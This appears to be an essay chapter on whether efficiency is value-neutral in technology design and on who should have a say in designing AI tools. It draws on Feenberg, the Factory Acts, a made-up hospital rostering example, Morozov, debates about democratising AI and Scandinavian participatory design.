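The 1844 Act was much milder than Feenberg's account implies. You and Tertzakian explain in *Child labour and industrialization* (2025) that it allowed children aged 8 to 12 to work up to six and a half hours a day if they also had three hours of school. They matched the age certificates and school records of children at cotton mills in Cheshire and Derbyshire with the 1851 census, and found that the census had missed a third of children's factory employment. In their view, neither the early Factory Acts nor new machinery reduced this employment quickly, and mill owners continued to find children useful until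 at least the middle of the century.

Other economists doubt that the laws did much. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, found that children's share of the workforce in English cotton mills had already fallen significantly before effective laws arrived in the early 1830s. The first mills hired children because adults without factory experience were not very productive there, and a generation later owners could hire adults with that experience. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli, whom Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4165* (2023) cites with approval, concluded that technology reduced the demand for child workers, that rising incomes reduced the supply, and that the Factory Acts did not cause the long-term decline. He also notes in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that most of the rules on child labour did not apply to the silk industry, which employed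 the largest proportion of children of any textile trade.

If Nardinelli is right, the example counts against Feenberg and strongly supports determinism, because machines and wages changed first, and Parliament then raised the moral standard where doing so had come to cost industry little. Historians still disagree about the causes, so Feenberg can safely conclude only that a moderate limit on children's hours did not ruin British industry, despite the owners' forecasts.

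The mill owners' calculations were not neutral either, even on the economists' account. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2024) supports the view that children competed with unskilled adults and so held down those adults' wages. A mill owner would have counted the lower wages as a saving that made the mill more efficient, without subtracting the income the adults lost.

### The price of a late change

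A made-up example shows how much of a decision efficiency can settle. A hospital has to fill 1,000 shifts a month and is choosing between three rostering programs. They differ in what the shifts cost and in how many late changes they cause (changes to a nurse's shifts after the roster is posted). The last two columns add a charge for each late change, £10 in the first and £50 in the second.

| Program | Monthly cost | Late changes | Total at £10 a change | Total at £50 a change |
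|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90,000 | 120 | £91,200 | £96,000 |
| B | £93,000 | 30 | £93,300 | £94,500 |
| C | £95,000 | 50 | £95,500 | £97,500 |

B costs less than C and causes fewer late changes. Nurses and accountants can therefore agree to reject C even if they disagree about everything else, provided nobody likes late changes. This comparison is useful because a hospital that chose C anyway would waste money and disrupt its nurses' lives needlessly. But it covers only the two measures in the table, cost and late changes. If C were the only program that let nurses swap shifts among themselves, somebody would have a reason to reconsider it.

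Choosing between A and B on these figures requires someone to put a price on a late change. A saves £3,000 but causes 90 more late changes, so the two programs break even if each one costs about £33 (£3,000 divided by 90). Anyone who thinks a late change costs less than that should choose A, and anyone who thinks it costs more should choose B.

Defining efficiency strictly as output per pound doesn't solve the problem. If the output is shifts filled, A is best at £90 a shift. If the output is shifts that went ahead as planned, and each late change affects a different shift, A delivers 880 at about £102 each, B delivers 970 at about £96, and C delivers 950 at £100. A drops from first place to last, behind even C, which everyone had agreed to reject in favour of B. Both ratios are correct, and a hospital could report either.

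A committee comparing A with B knows that it faces a choice, but the choice is much easier to miss once it is inside a program. If the program's objective combines money and late changes in one score, it sets how much money avoiding a late change is worth. If developers leave late changes out, that value is zero, and the program will favour rosters like A's even though nobody decided that a nurse's cancelled evening didn't matter.

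Other ways of building the program still put a price on late changes but make it harder to see. A developer might set a firm limit of 50 late changes a month, which treats the first 50 as free and the fifty-first as worse than any expense. Or the developer might train a model to imitate the rosters that head nurses drew up in the past. If those nurses regularly accepted 90 late changes to save £3,000, the model will learn to make the same trade-off, including on wards where people now consider it a bad one.

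### Costs that nobody lists

Feenberg claims more than the roster example can support. He writes that raising a standard means changing the definition of the object, not paying a price for some other good. Economists will object that a cost exists even when nobody itemises it. Suppose the hospital buys B and 30 late changes a month becomes the normal limit. In ten years the staff may have forgotten that A was an option, but the hospital will still be spending £3,000 a month that could have paid for 33 more shifts at A's rates. Patients might well have preferred the extra shifts.

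Feenberg answers that efficiency in everyday use covers only the narrow range of things that firms actually vary, and that this is the sense that matters for public decisions. This seems right as a description of how people keep accounts, but it doesn't bring back the £3,000. Feenberg partly concedes this when he says that cost-benefit studies have some use while a standard is changing, and can help rank policies if economists make them without prejudice. He objects that the results often depend on very rough guesses at the money value of things like an asthma attack or a day's trout fishing, and that nobody should build a universal theory of the costs of regulation on them. That objection is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than saying there was no price.

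Feenberg would do better to point out that A also has a hidden cost. Its 90 extra late changes cost money for nurses who have to find a babysitter, and the hospital's accounts don't include that expense. Elsewhere in the essay, he does discuss harms that technology imposes on outsiders, and he wants designers to take them into account. Economists call these harms externalities and would mostly agree with him, but they would add that the remedy is to find the right price.

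The hospital could try to find the price of a late change by paying nurses a bonus for accepting one. If enough nurses volunteered at £20 a time, A would cost £92,400 and B £93,600. A would be the better buy, and no nurse would work a changed shift against her will. This is a good answer, and it uses the nurses' own valuation instead of a manager's guess. But it assumes that nurses can refuse late changes. If managers can order them, a nurse would have to pay to avoid one, and a nurse with little money may offer very little to escape a change she hates. The two arrangements can produce different prices, so somebody has to decide which right nurses have before the market can set a price.

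### Designs that avoid the choice

Feenberg also answers the economists by arguing that engineering differs from trade, where more of one thing means less of another. A good inventor, he argues, looks for "elegant designs" that serve several purposes with a single mechanism. In his view, trade-offs arise mainly in periods of change. When a new group makes demands after a machine is already in use, meeting them has a visible cost, and a clumsy attempt will reduce efficiency. He says that somebody usually then finds a better design that removes the trade-off.

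The doctor pump is an excellent example, better than the thicker boiler walls he mentions. Captains had been choosing between leaving quickly and keeping the boiler safe, and the pump let them do both. But it came into wide use before there was an effective law, which shows that practical people can solve a problem with an elegant design without a political victory to prompt them.

Such inventions don't end trade-offs either. Suppose a programmer builds program D, which costs £89,000 and causes 25 late changes. D beats A, B and C, and everyone should welcome it. But the programmer can presumably adjust D to save another £1,000 by allowing more late changes, and someone must again decide whether the saving is worth it, now at a lower level of cost. A good search program makes this more likely, because it keeps going until it can't improve one thing without giving up some of another. Feenberg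 is right that nobody should assume today's trade-offs are permanent, but a hospital that has to sign a contract this month must choose among the programs that exist.

Feenberg also relies on cases that ended well. After describing the boilers and the child workers, he writes that one can often ignore arguments that a new standard will soon silence. People only learn afterwards which standards deserved to win, so this advice would have been equally useful to supporters of a bad one. The print unions and managers who kept machinery needlessly heavy, to keep women out of the better-paid jobs, also had a stable standard that looked technical. Even the boiler law had a failure. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers revolted after the Treasury Department introduced a patented safety guard on steamboats under the 1852 Act. To justify the word "usually",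 Feenberg would need to count successes and failures, and two cases are too few. None of this affects his four steps, which would hold even if most new standards turned out badly.

### Competitors

Choosing B may cost a hospital only £3,000 a month, but a firm in a crowded market may go out of business if it picks the costlier design, and then its considerate choice will have helped nobody. Graham made this argument in 1844, when he said that British manufacturers faced close competition from foreign ones and that shorter hours would be fatal. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle notes that many factory owners made the same argument for employing children.

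Feenberg's account of codes contains most of a reply. When a standard binds every firm, each can treat it as a fixed cost and compete on everything else. Some steamboat owners seem to have understood this. Langlois and colleagues report that owners themselves pushed for the part of the 1852 Act that let inspectors license engineers. One possible reason is that every owner was tempted to save money by hiring unqualified men, and a common rule removed the temptation. (Another is that it shifted some of the cost of training onto other people.)

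This works only against competitors the rule covers. That was enough for steamboats on American rivers, since foreign boats could hardly undercut them. Cloth was sold abroad, and the 1844 Act was too mild to show what a strict one would have done to exports. Hospitals are more like the steamboats, because a ward in Leeds does not lose patients to a cheaper ward abroad. The objection is stronger for software firms that sell the same program in many countries, although a large enough group of customers can still refuse to buy anything below its standard. Competition can also favour the considerate design, because if late changes drive nurses away, the hospital with program A will have to pay to replace them.

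### Morozov and the Efficiency Lobby

All of this assumes that a computer should work towards a goal. Evgeny Morozov, who writes on technology and politics, thinks the founders of AI accepted this far too easily. In *The AI We Deserve* (2024), an essay that opened a forum in the magazine Boston Review, he argues that from the 1950s AI researchers equated intelligence with reaching goals. The General Problem Solver, a 1957 program, worked best with a clearly defined goal and rules fixed at the start. Researchers imagined using the Perceptron, an early neural network, to pick out enemy targets in satellite images.

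He attributes this partly to funding but more to cybernetics, a field that studied how feedback lets machines such as thermostats and guided missiles behave as if they had goals. Cybernetics also suited companies, government agencies and the military, which wanted smoother operations and tighter control from above. He calls them the "Efficiency Lobby", and there was no "Humanity Lobby" to ask for anything else.

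Morozov takes his alternative from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist. Storm imagined a Stone Age man strolling with no particular aim who notices a stone that would make a good spearhead. He gets the idea for the project from the stone, and if the spearhead goes wrong he can find another use for it. Morozov wants technology that helps people discover what they want as they go along, as this man does. He also admires the Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky, who hoped to use computers to work out the consequences and costs of several paths of national development so that citizens could choose among them. A rostering program based on Varsavsky's idea would calculate A and B, show the staff what each involved, and let them decide.

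Although he could not code, he used one of the new chatbots to build a language-learning app in less than an afternoon, after noticing that he might be able to link three services. He grants that such models are far more open-ended than older AI. But he objects that their makers charge by use and so have no reason to help people share or reuse the answers they have already paid for.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, gave the most damaging reply to Morozov's history. The same American defence budget that paid for AI also paid for early work on personal computing and for the network that became the internet, and neither was a tool for replacing clerks. Tang adds that cybernetics was the main influence on both, and blames the later narrowing on Vietnam-era laws that stopped the military from funding basic research, which left its research agency to concentrate on weapons. If so,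 neither military money nor cybernetics is enough to explain why AI was narrow. In his published response, Morozov does not address the point about the defence budget. He takes up Tang's other examples, such as Japanese factories that gave workers a part in improving production, and objects that those factories remained hierarchical and still aimed at higher output.

In *Trust Issues*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) see nothing wrong with pursuing goals, and remark that Morozov was pursuing one when he studied his languages. They object that a handful of companies decide in secret what data to use and which values their models embody. Morozov replied that he had never rejected problem-solving and that Storm's wanderer also has long-term projects. He says such goals come from culture, history and society, but their exact form depends on how each person interprets them. This describes the Minitel's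 users reasonably well, since they reinterpreted a database terminal as a way of meeting people. It fits a hospital ward less well, because somebody has to be on duty at three in the morning and everyone knows this in advance.

Two of the respondents blame particular objectives, which brings them closer to Feenberg. The musician Brian Eno wrote that the instruction to "maximize engagement" was enough to fill social media with hostility. In her Boston Review reply, Wendy Liu, a writer and former software engineer, gave the example of a sales bot that pushes customers to buy more because a company wants the money and has built that aim into it, not because the bot is intelligent. In the terms of the roster example, the companies gave no weight to anything their objectives left out.

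Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist whose earlier work the essay discusses, thought Morozov had overlooked care. He compared AI to an official who understands your concern but has to follow the rules, and he saw no gain in replacing uncaring efficient machines with uncaring playful ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the roster with a better price, because a price of £33 or £50 is the same for every nurse. A head nurse who knows that one of them has a dying father can ask someone else this month, without working out what the exception is worth.

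### Choosing without a vote

Morozov quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as saying that AI would have grown much more slowly in the United States if its founders had had to persuade other scientists on advisory committees to fund it. Morozov takes this as an admission that the field had an undemocratic start. Someone who thinks efficiency is enough could take the same remark as a good reason not to consult people.

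Someone can accept every figure in the roster example and still deny that nurses should vote on the price of a late change. A chief nurse could set it after talking to people who had resigned, a regulator could set it for all hospitals, or the bonus scheme could reveal it. A vote can also get the price wrong. If most staff work regular days, they may put too low a price on late changes to night shifts. Feenberg's four steps lead to the conclusion that somebody has to make a choice of values, but they don't establish who should make it.

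Feenberg replies that groups that had no part in the original design have to press their interests politically, and that insiders whom the design already suits see those interests as mere ideology. Managers who never have their own evenings cancelled may not think of late schedule changes as a harm, in which case the objective will give those changes no weight at all. This is a strong reason to hear from nurses before anyone writes the specification, but a careful manager could hear from them and still make the decision alone. To show that nurses should share in the decision, Feenberg also needs the moral premise that people who will bear the burden of a choice have a claim to help make it, even if somebody else would have chosen the same thing.

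## Why should the people affected have a say?

Gerald Doppelt accepts Feenberg's argument that efficiency isn't neutral, but objects in *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* that the argument doesn't show how technology ought to be designed.

Doppelt thinks Feenberg needs a way to tell which demands deserve to succeed. Suppose office workers win slightly safer equipment, and other people who weren't consulted lose their jobs as a result. The workers have gained power over a technology, but Doppelt would not call this democratic without knowing who lost and what position they already had in society. He also thinks Feenberg overlooks opponents who appeal to property rights instead of efficiency. For example, a manager could turn down a nurse's request about the roster because the hospital owns the software and may run it as it likes. Proving that efficiency isn't neutral would not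 answer that argument.

Doppelt himself judges whether a change in technology is democratic by whether it makes people more equal. Disabled people who campaigned for ramps wanted the same access to public life as other citizens, and winning made them more equal. By contrast, he regards what happened with the Minitel as ordinary market behaviour, because its users got a network they enjoyed and its owner got a more lucrative one. He adds that ramps would have been a democratic change even if others had secured them, though disabled people also won recognition as citizens by campaigning for themselves.

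In his published reply, *Democratizing Technology*, Feenberg judges changes by whether they help people develop their capacities. He calls this a "humanistic" tradition, counts universal education among its achievements, and says that racism plainly fails its test. He observes that businesses rarely rely on ownership alone to defend themselves when public health or legal rights are at stake. They also argue that leaving them alone is efficient, so criticising that claim weakens their defence. He thinks fair procedures and good results both matter, as with the AIDS patients who wanted a say in the trials mainly because they wanted treatment. He agrees that a reform from above can be democratic in substance, but thinks such reforms are uncommon.

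Feenberg's standard can rule out racism, but it can't help a ward choose between protecting weekends and protecting sleep, since people need both to flourish. Doppelt's standard is equality, which a fair-minded designer could often provide without giving nurses a vote. The case for giving the people affected a say therefore needs other arguments.

### Being affected

The simplest argument is that people should share in decisions that affect them. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, which *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) credits to Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas.

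Richard Sclove made a similar argument about machines in *Democracy and Technology* (1995). He starts from the premise that citizens should be able to help shape the basic circumstances of their society. Technologies deeply affect those circumstances and are part of them, so he concludes that citizens should have democratic control over technology too. His opening example is Ibieca, a Spanish village that got running water in the early 1970s. Families no longer had to fetch water from the fountain, and as they bought washing machines, fewer women met at the public washbasin. Nobody had decided that the village should lose its meeting places. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) quotes a passage in which Sclove lists other ways technologies work as social structures, such as compelling physical compliance and affecting people who never use them.

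The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is much too broad if taken literally. A nurse's resignation affects everyone on her ward for the next month, but nobody thinks her colleagues should vote on whether she may leave. Supporters therefore have to limit the principle to decisions that affect people's basic interests and that nobody has a right to make alone. The principle is also circular, because who is affected depends on the decision they are supposed to make. For example, agency nurses have a stake in a rostering program only if the ward chooses one that calls in agency staff.

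Deciding how much influence each person should have is just as hard. A ward might have 20 nurses who work days and 10 who work nights, all voting on how heavily the program should penalise late changes to night shifts. With one vote each, the day staff can outvote the people whose sleep is at stake. If votes are weighted by stakes, the night staff can win only if each of their votes counts for more than two day votes. Somebody has to judge whether their stake is that much larger, which is another form of the original problem of deciding how heavily to penalise a late change.

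Mushkani and colleagues argue that every individual and community affected by AI should have a right to help govern it, including setting its objectives and deciding which risks are acceptable. This goes beyond the right to an explanation or to contest a decision, which mostly helps one person with one result. They compare AI to utilities and schools, as infrastructure that people depend on and that needs collective management. Their four-tier ladder of participation starts with consumers, who can at most fill in a survey, and rises through company and government control to control by citizens.

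Apart from democratic legitimacy, they give three reasons for the right. Large datasets may fail to capture the values of minorities, a few firms that filter information could narrow what people come to believe, and AI learns from data that the public produced. The argument from data adds the most, because it gives a claim even to people who never come across the tool. But supplying material doesn't usually bring control over the product, just as a farmer who sells milk has no say in how the cheese is made. People whose posts a company took without asking have a stronger complaint, but letting them withhold their posts would answer most of it without giving them a say in the design. The comparison with infrastructure also fits a model that screens most of a country's job applicants much better than it fits a program used on one ward.

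### Bosses and governments

Nurses can make a narrower claim against their employer. Citizens are entitled to vote because a state has authority over them. Managers also have authority over workers and can punish them for disobeying. If the two kinds of authority are alike in the ways that matter, workers should have a vote too. *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras, 2016) considers six objections to this comparison, including that shareholders own the firm and that workers agreed to the job, and rejects them all.

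Defenders of the analogy between firms and states often answer an objection by applying it to the state. In *Firms, States, and Democracy*, González-Ricoy (2014) illustrates this with the objections that employees lack the expertise to run a firm and that only those who supply the capital should have a say. Most citizens could not run a ministry, yet they vote, and people who buy government bonds don't get extra votes. He defends this method only with qualifications, because it depends on how similar firms and states are.

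A hospital differs from a state in some important ways. It cannot imprison a nurse, and the state can overrule it. She also chose the job and can resign. In *The Republican Case for Workplace Democracy* (2014), González-Ricoy replies to this last point that resigning without losing anything is neither possible nor desirable. (One reason may be that a hospital would hardly bother to train nurses who could leave the next day without loss.) He also argues that contracts and labour laws can't cover everything, so managers will always have some discretion, and workers need democratic control over how managers use it.

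The chance to resign still matters, because a nurse who could start at another hospital on Monday needs a vote less than a courier who depends on one app for her rent. Workers with a vote on the board might also leave decisions about software to managers. But a vote for couriers that didn't cover the app would exclude much of what a boss decides. The analogy doesn't support giving patients a say, because they don't work for the hospital.

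### What users know

Another argument is that tools will be better if users help make the decisions, because users know things designers don't. For example, a night nurse may know which run of shifts leaves her unfit to drive home, even if no record shows it.

People have good reason to hide what they know if managers may use it against them, as delivery companies did with couriers' tricks. They are probably more open when they have some control over what happens next. A hospital that gathers this knowledge from interviews, surveys and records of swapped shifts, but lets its own experts decide, may therefore miss some of it.

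Surveys also work only if someone asks the right question and understands the answer. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) discusses a harder case from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus. An institution asks people of colour about the small slights they experience, then wants proof that each one was not a misunderstanding. They can speak, but the institution cannot use what they say. A nurse who finds a roster exhausting could meet the same response from developers who accept only numbers.

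These are good reasons for designers to work closely with users and let them correct mistakes, but they don't establish that users have a right to decide. The argument depends on results, so it would no longer apply if a good survey produced an equally good tool. Users' knowledge may also benefit mainly the owner. Wielinga and Buijsman warn of "epistemic exploitation", in which people with little power do the work of explaining their lives and someone else profits.

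### Power over people

Wielinga and Buijsman want the people affected by a tool to have a say in it, even if the tool turns out no better. They rely on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who holds that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they can't do the same in return. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare this to living under a benevolent dictator, who treats his subjects well but can stop at any time. They think developers who invite users to take part but remain free to ignore them have a milder form of the same power.

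Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. People may have valued being heard, or they may have tried the alternatives and found the algorithm's division was the best, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge. Either way, the experiment measured how fair the process seemed, and a cynical employer could create the same impression by offering an option to change results that hardly anyone uses.

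Even if power over people must be justified to them, it doesn't follow that they should share in it. A judge owes a defendant reasons and a hearing, but the defendant gets no vote on the verdict. A hospital might owe nurses an explanation of the roster and an independent appeal, but no part in designing the program. But an appeal checks the roster against rules somebody has already chosen. Defendants can at least vote for the legislature that makes the criminal law, whereas staff nurses often have no control over whoever sets the program's weights. So the argument supports giving affected people some power over the rules, though they could exercise it through Parliament instead of on a design team.

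### Buyers and experts

Customers already have some power over design because they can buy something else. For many tools this is better than a vote. Someone who dislikes a photo app can delete it without attending a meeting, and ten groups with different tastes can have ten apps, whereas a vote might leave them all with one. Customer choice works less well when an employer or agency buys the tool. Doppelt notes that consumers "vote" with their dollars, which means richer people have more votes. And in Ibieca, each family could sensibly welcome a tap at home without wanting the fountain deserted, because no household was ever offered a choice about the fountain.

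Technology companies often use "democratizing AI" to mean giving more people access to it. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* objects that democracy is about making decisions together on fair and equal terms, which wider access does not provide. Wider access can even conflict with democratic decisions. In an example from *Democratising AI* (2023), the public prefers to restrict certain systems, so respecting its wishes would mean giving fewer people access.

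The case for leaving decisions to experts is strongest on safety. A nurse can use a drug-dosing program for years without meeting the rare error that kills someone, and steamboat passengers kept buying tickets while boilers were still exploding. A common reply, made in an essay published by Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, is that good decisions about AI also require other kinds of expertise besides technical knowledge. Donahue makes a less common argument in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, which is that epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, would deny a people the chance to achieve something moral together. That would be little comfort to a patient harmed by a mistake most people had supported. The argument is more persuasive about goals than about facts. Experts could estimate a risk, while the people exposed to it help decide whether it is worth taking.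 Nurses and patients may also want to help decide which risks the experts study.

### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is the best-known critic of calls for participation. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he gives five objections to the demand that more people take a larger part in more decisions about AI.

He first argues that the demand rests on weak grounds. Participation is slow and expensive and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he thinks it is justified where power is coercive, where its effects are pervasive, or where people are bound together in a system of cooperation. He thinks AI creates none of these conditions. A welfare office, for example, already had power over claimants before it used any software.

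Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it. This is true of many uses, but calling it "coercion" stretches the word so far that it would also cover electricity. Wielinga and Buijsman make the better reply that social networks and search engines have their influence only because of their algorithms, so nobody can attribute it to an older institution. They also cite research showing that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often introduced algorithms on their own authority. Neither point helps much with a rostering program, which takes over a power the hospital already had.

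Himmelreich also thinks new forms of participation are redundant because they overlap with existing structures of government. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave too much undecided. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, would not mean that voters had approved of replacing translators with AI. Himmelreich could fairly respond that a free society deliberately leaves many choices open, including most decisions about whom to employ. A gap in the law is a reason for participation only where the choice gives somebody serious power over others.

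His third objection is that participation takes resources, and the people who most need a voice have the least time, money and freedom to organise. Wielinga and Buijsman largely agree. They suggest paying participants and giving them control over how AI is governed, which takes less work than designing it. They also accept that where people cannot take part effectively, it would be unfair to ask them to.

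Himmelreich adds that participation is morally short-sighted and creates its own oversights. Nurses who spend months arguing about weekends could easily forget the patients. But the Taiwanese developers left out harm to patients even though no staff nurses were involved. Any small group will miss things, which is a good reason to have outsiders check its work, whether or not its members are experts.

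Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it, such as discriminatory hiring software, because a majority may not mind the discrimination. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that gave oppressed groups effective representation would probably help, and add that their case doesn't depend on results alone. This seems reasonable, but where discrimination is already illegal, an auditor and a court would probably help a job applicant more than a seat on a panel would.

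Despite his title, Himmelreich wants to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic, rather than add more participation. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with him that not everybody needs to be involved, and prefer to involve representatives of the affected groups. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratization may have drawbacks.

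### When people with a say would harm others

Users sometimes want tools that hurt other people. The property owners who drove teenagers away with the "mosquito" were its users, and consulting them would only have made the device more effective. A tenant-screening program designed with landlords could likewise harm tenants. Adding tenants to the design group would help, but perhaps not if landlords outnumbered them. Feenberg counts participation as democratic only if it respects civil rights.

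Majorities can also mistreat minorities. Feenberg says white workers who used their power to oppress another race would fail other democratic tests, even if the procedure was democratic. Wielinga and Buijsman think majority voting is unlikely to be enough, and follow Young in wanting guaranteed representation for oppressed groups. On the imaginary ward, the ten night nurses could have their own representatives or a veto over late changes to their shifts. A veto would protect them well, but it would also let ten people block a change that helped all thirty. It therefore makes most sense for serious matters such as sleep and safety.

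The hardest conflicts are between users and affected people who don't use the tool. Nurses might prefer longer shifts because they would get more whole days off, but patients would then have to rely on nurses in their eleventh hour of work. A vote among nurses would not count the patients' interests. Most patients are not on the ward long enough to join a design group, and some are too ill. A patients' organisation or a regulator may have to act for them, using evidence about errors late in a shift. It is probably fairest for outside rules to limit the length of shifts and for nurses to choose among the rosters those rules allow.

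### Which tools the arguments cover

| Argument | Where it is strong | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| People should share in decisions that affect them | Systems that shape a whole community, such as search engines | Tools with slight effects on a great many people |
| Employers govern their workers | Rostering programs, courier apps, software that monitors staff | Consumer apps, and any effects on patients or customers |
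| Users know things that designers don't | Specialised tools that people use every day at work | Rare faults that users are unlikely to notice |
| Power over people needs justification to them | Welfare checks, credit scoring, hiring and policing | Apps that people can easily give up |

All four arguments apply to nurses who work under a rostering program. Patients can rely mainly on the argument that the program affects them, although the effects on them may be more serious than any on the staff. For a photo editor, only the argument from users' knowledge has much force, and a firm that ignores its users will probably lose them to another app. Welfare claimants have a strong case for a say in the software a welfare office uses, even though they never operate it, because they can't take their claim to a competitor.

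It is harder to decide who should have a say over chatbots. A person can usually stop using one unless her employer requires it, but stopping will not protect her from how chatbots affect her trade or her children's schooling. Most people have some stake in how chatbots work, though usually a small one, and the all-affected principle gives little guidance on how to divide a decision among millions of people.

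## How is an AI tool designed together with its users?

A few dozen people can share a decision more easily than millions can, and researchers and trade unions have been trying to do this with decisions about workplace computers since 1970. That year, the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard began working with the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union. As computers arrived in its members' factories, he helped local union clubs study them and decide what to ask for.

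The unions needed help because, as Pelle Ehn explains in *Scandinavian Design*, bargaining over a computer system is unlike bargaining over pay. A pay claim can be expressed as a number and negotiated fairly quickly, but a computer system takes a long time to design, its effects are hard to quantify, and workers need technical knowledge as well as experience to judge it.

In 1975 Norwegian unions won the first collective agreement on new computer systems, which let them appoint "data shop stewards". Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 required employers to negotiate before making major changes to production, but employers could decide alone if the talks failed. Prime Minister Olof Palme called the Act the greatest reform since universal suffrage, and Ehn reports that many union members who had expected a reform on that scale were disappointed.

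DEMOS, a Swedish project of the later 1970s, worked out a way for unions to negotiate over new systems. Its researchers deliberately took the workers' side. Swedish employers and unions had tried to redesign jobs together in earlier experiments, but they had different aims. Managers mainly wanted to solve personnel problems such as staff turnover, while unions wanted more influence. Ehn and his colleagues concluded that good analysis could not remove a conflict of interest.

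The Nordic graphic workers' unions started the UTOPIA project in 1981, when computers were about to change how newspapers laid out pages and prepared pictures. The unions tried to design technology themselves because a union that only negotiates over other people's designs has to choose among whatever suppliers offer. Five union members and researchers from Sweden and Denmark wrote requirements for a system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing, and they studied a pilot version of its image software in daily production at the newspaper Aftonbladet.

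In *Co-operative Design* (2000), Bødker, Ehn and colleagues looked back on the project and thought the pilot mattered less than what people had learned from it. Union members had come to understand the new technology at least as well as their employers did, and designers had a new set of methods. But work in the early 1980s had not become much more rewarding, because managers opposed the changes to work that unions wanted, and unions opposed the technology that managers wanted. Swedish workplaces later moved in the direction the unions had favoured, with top managers' support, after the unions had lost much of their strength. It is hard to say how much of this the projects caused.

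One success that Bødker and colleagues mention worked more like the steamboat code than like co-design. TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, certified computer equipment that met its environmental standards. By 2000, more than 100 million people were using certified equipment or at least a certified screen, and most did not know that the label came from a union.

### Cardboard printers and waxed cards

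UTOPIA's graphic workers had skills they could not fully put into words, and they had to specify equipment they had never used. Bauhaus Dessau describes mock-ups and prototypes as the breakthrough. The team made a laser printer out of cardboard and computer mice out of wood, put the menus on paper, and used slides to show what would appear on the screen at each step. The workers then laid out pages using these mock-ups. A worker who reached for a tool the designers had forgotten would notice at once, whereas the gap might go unnoticed in a written specification until the real machine arrived.

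The team also had a box of waxed cards for trying out different ways of organising the work. New equipment often moves a task from one person to another, and the cards let people discuss who should do which job before a machine determined it.

The future workshop is another method from this tradition. People first list what is wrong with their present situation, then imagine a better one without worrying about costs or rules, and finally look for parts of it that they could achieve. Nurses might begin by complaining that rosters arrive too late and end by asking for earlier notice instead of new software, which would be a good result. In *Participatory Design that Matters*, Bødker and Kyng (2018) recall that participatory design was originally as much about possibilities and alternatives as about specific solutions.

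Once a design looks promising, users try a working prototype on real tasks, as Aftonbladet did with the image software. On a ward, a program and the head nurse could each draw up next month's roster, and the staff could compare the two before either took effect.

These methods require so little technical knowledge that children can use them. In the KidStory project (1998 to 2001), schoolchildren in Sweden and England designed storytelling machines with adults. One mock-up included a die, which the team later turned into a working recorder for sound and pictures.

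The methods take time, and someone has to pay attention to who holds power. Bødker and colleagues describe a later project at the Danish labour inspection service, where participants sometimes had trouble getting time away from their normal work. The researchers admit that they occasionally worked with one group without thinking much about its position in the organisation. They found that a friendly atmosphere can easily distract everyone from questions of power until a real one comes up.

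### When behaviour comes from data

A cardboard mock-up of a printer is useful because everyone can agree what the real printer will do when someone presses the button. A paper mock-up of a rostering program can show where the buttons go, but not who it will schedule to work at Christmas. If the program learns from data, even its developers may not know that until they have trained it.

Elmqvist and colleagues identify several features of AI systems that make co-design harder. Developers shape a learning system indirectly, through training data and feedback, so people without technical training struggle to predict or dispute what it does. Some systems give different outputs for the same input, so users can't settle all the standards in advance and have to keep deciding what is acceptable as they see more of the system's behaviour. A system may also change when developers retrain it on newer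 data or users feed it different material.

People may also be unable to predict their own reactions. Elmqvist and colleagues tested a prototype that generated pictures for pairs of professional designers working on a brief. The designers welcomed the pictures while they were collecting ideas quickly, but consistently put them aside when they began to choose and refine, although the program didn't require this. An interview beforehand might well have missed this pattern, which is a good reason to let users try a rough version early.

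The older methods still suit some decisions about an AI tool, and others need new ones. On a ward they might look like this:

| Decision | Technique | What nurses would do |
|---|---|---|
| What the problem is, and whether AI would help | Future workshop | List what is wrong with the rosters before anyone proposes a program |
| Which data to use | Going through sample records together | Point out records that are misleading or too private |
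| What counts as a good roster | Comparing pairs of examples, or giving points to each factor | Choose between two rosters, many times over |
| How the tool fits into the work | Mock-up, then prototype | Request leave and swap shifts on a trial version |
| Whether the tool is good enough | Choosing measures and reading the results together | Decide whether to count broken sleep as well as planning time |
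| What to change after release | Regular reviews | Report rosters that have become worse and ask for a correction |

Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, propose sharing a similar range of decisions over recommender systems, the programs that choose which songs, articles or products to show people. Platform developers now usually test their own ideas on past data, then release them to some users and count clicks or purchases. Users take part mainly as evaluators, often without knowing it, and developers decide what the clicks mean.

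Under the proposal, users and creators would help choose the data, the objective and the measures of success, and would have an equal say in whether to release the system. On a music service, for example, listeners may want to hear about new songs from their favourite artists, and artists may be tired of a system that keeps promoting their old hits. The platform also has to make enough money to survive. The discussion would start from these needs, without assuming that anyone needs a recommender.

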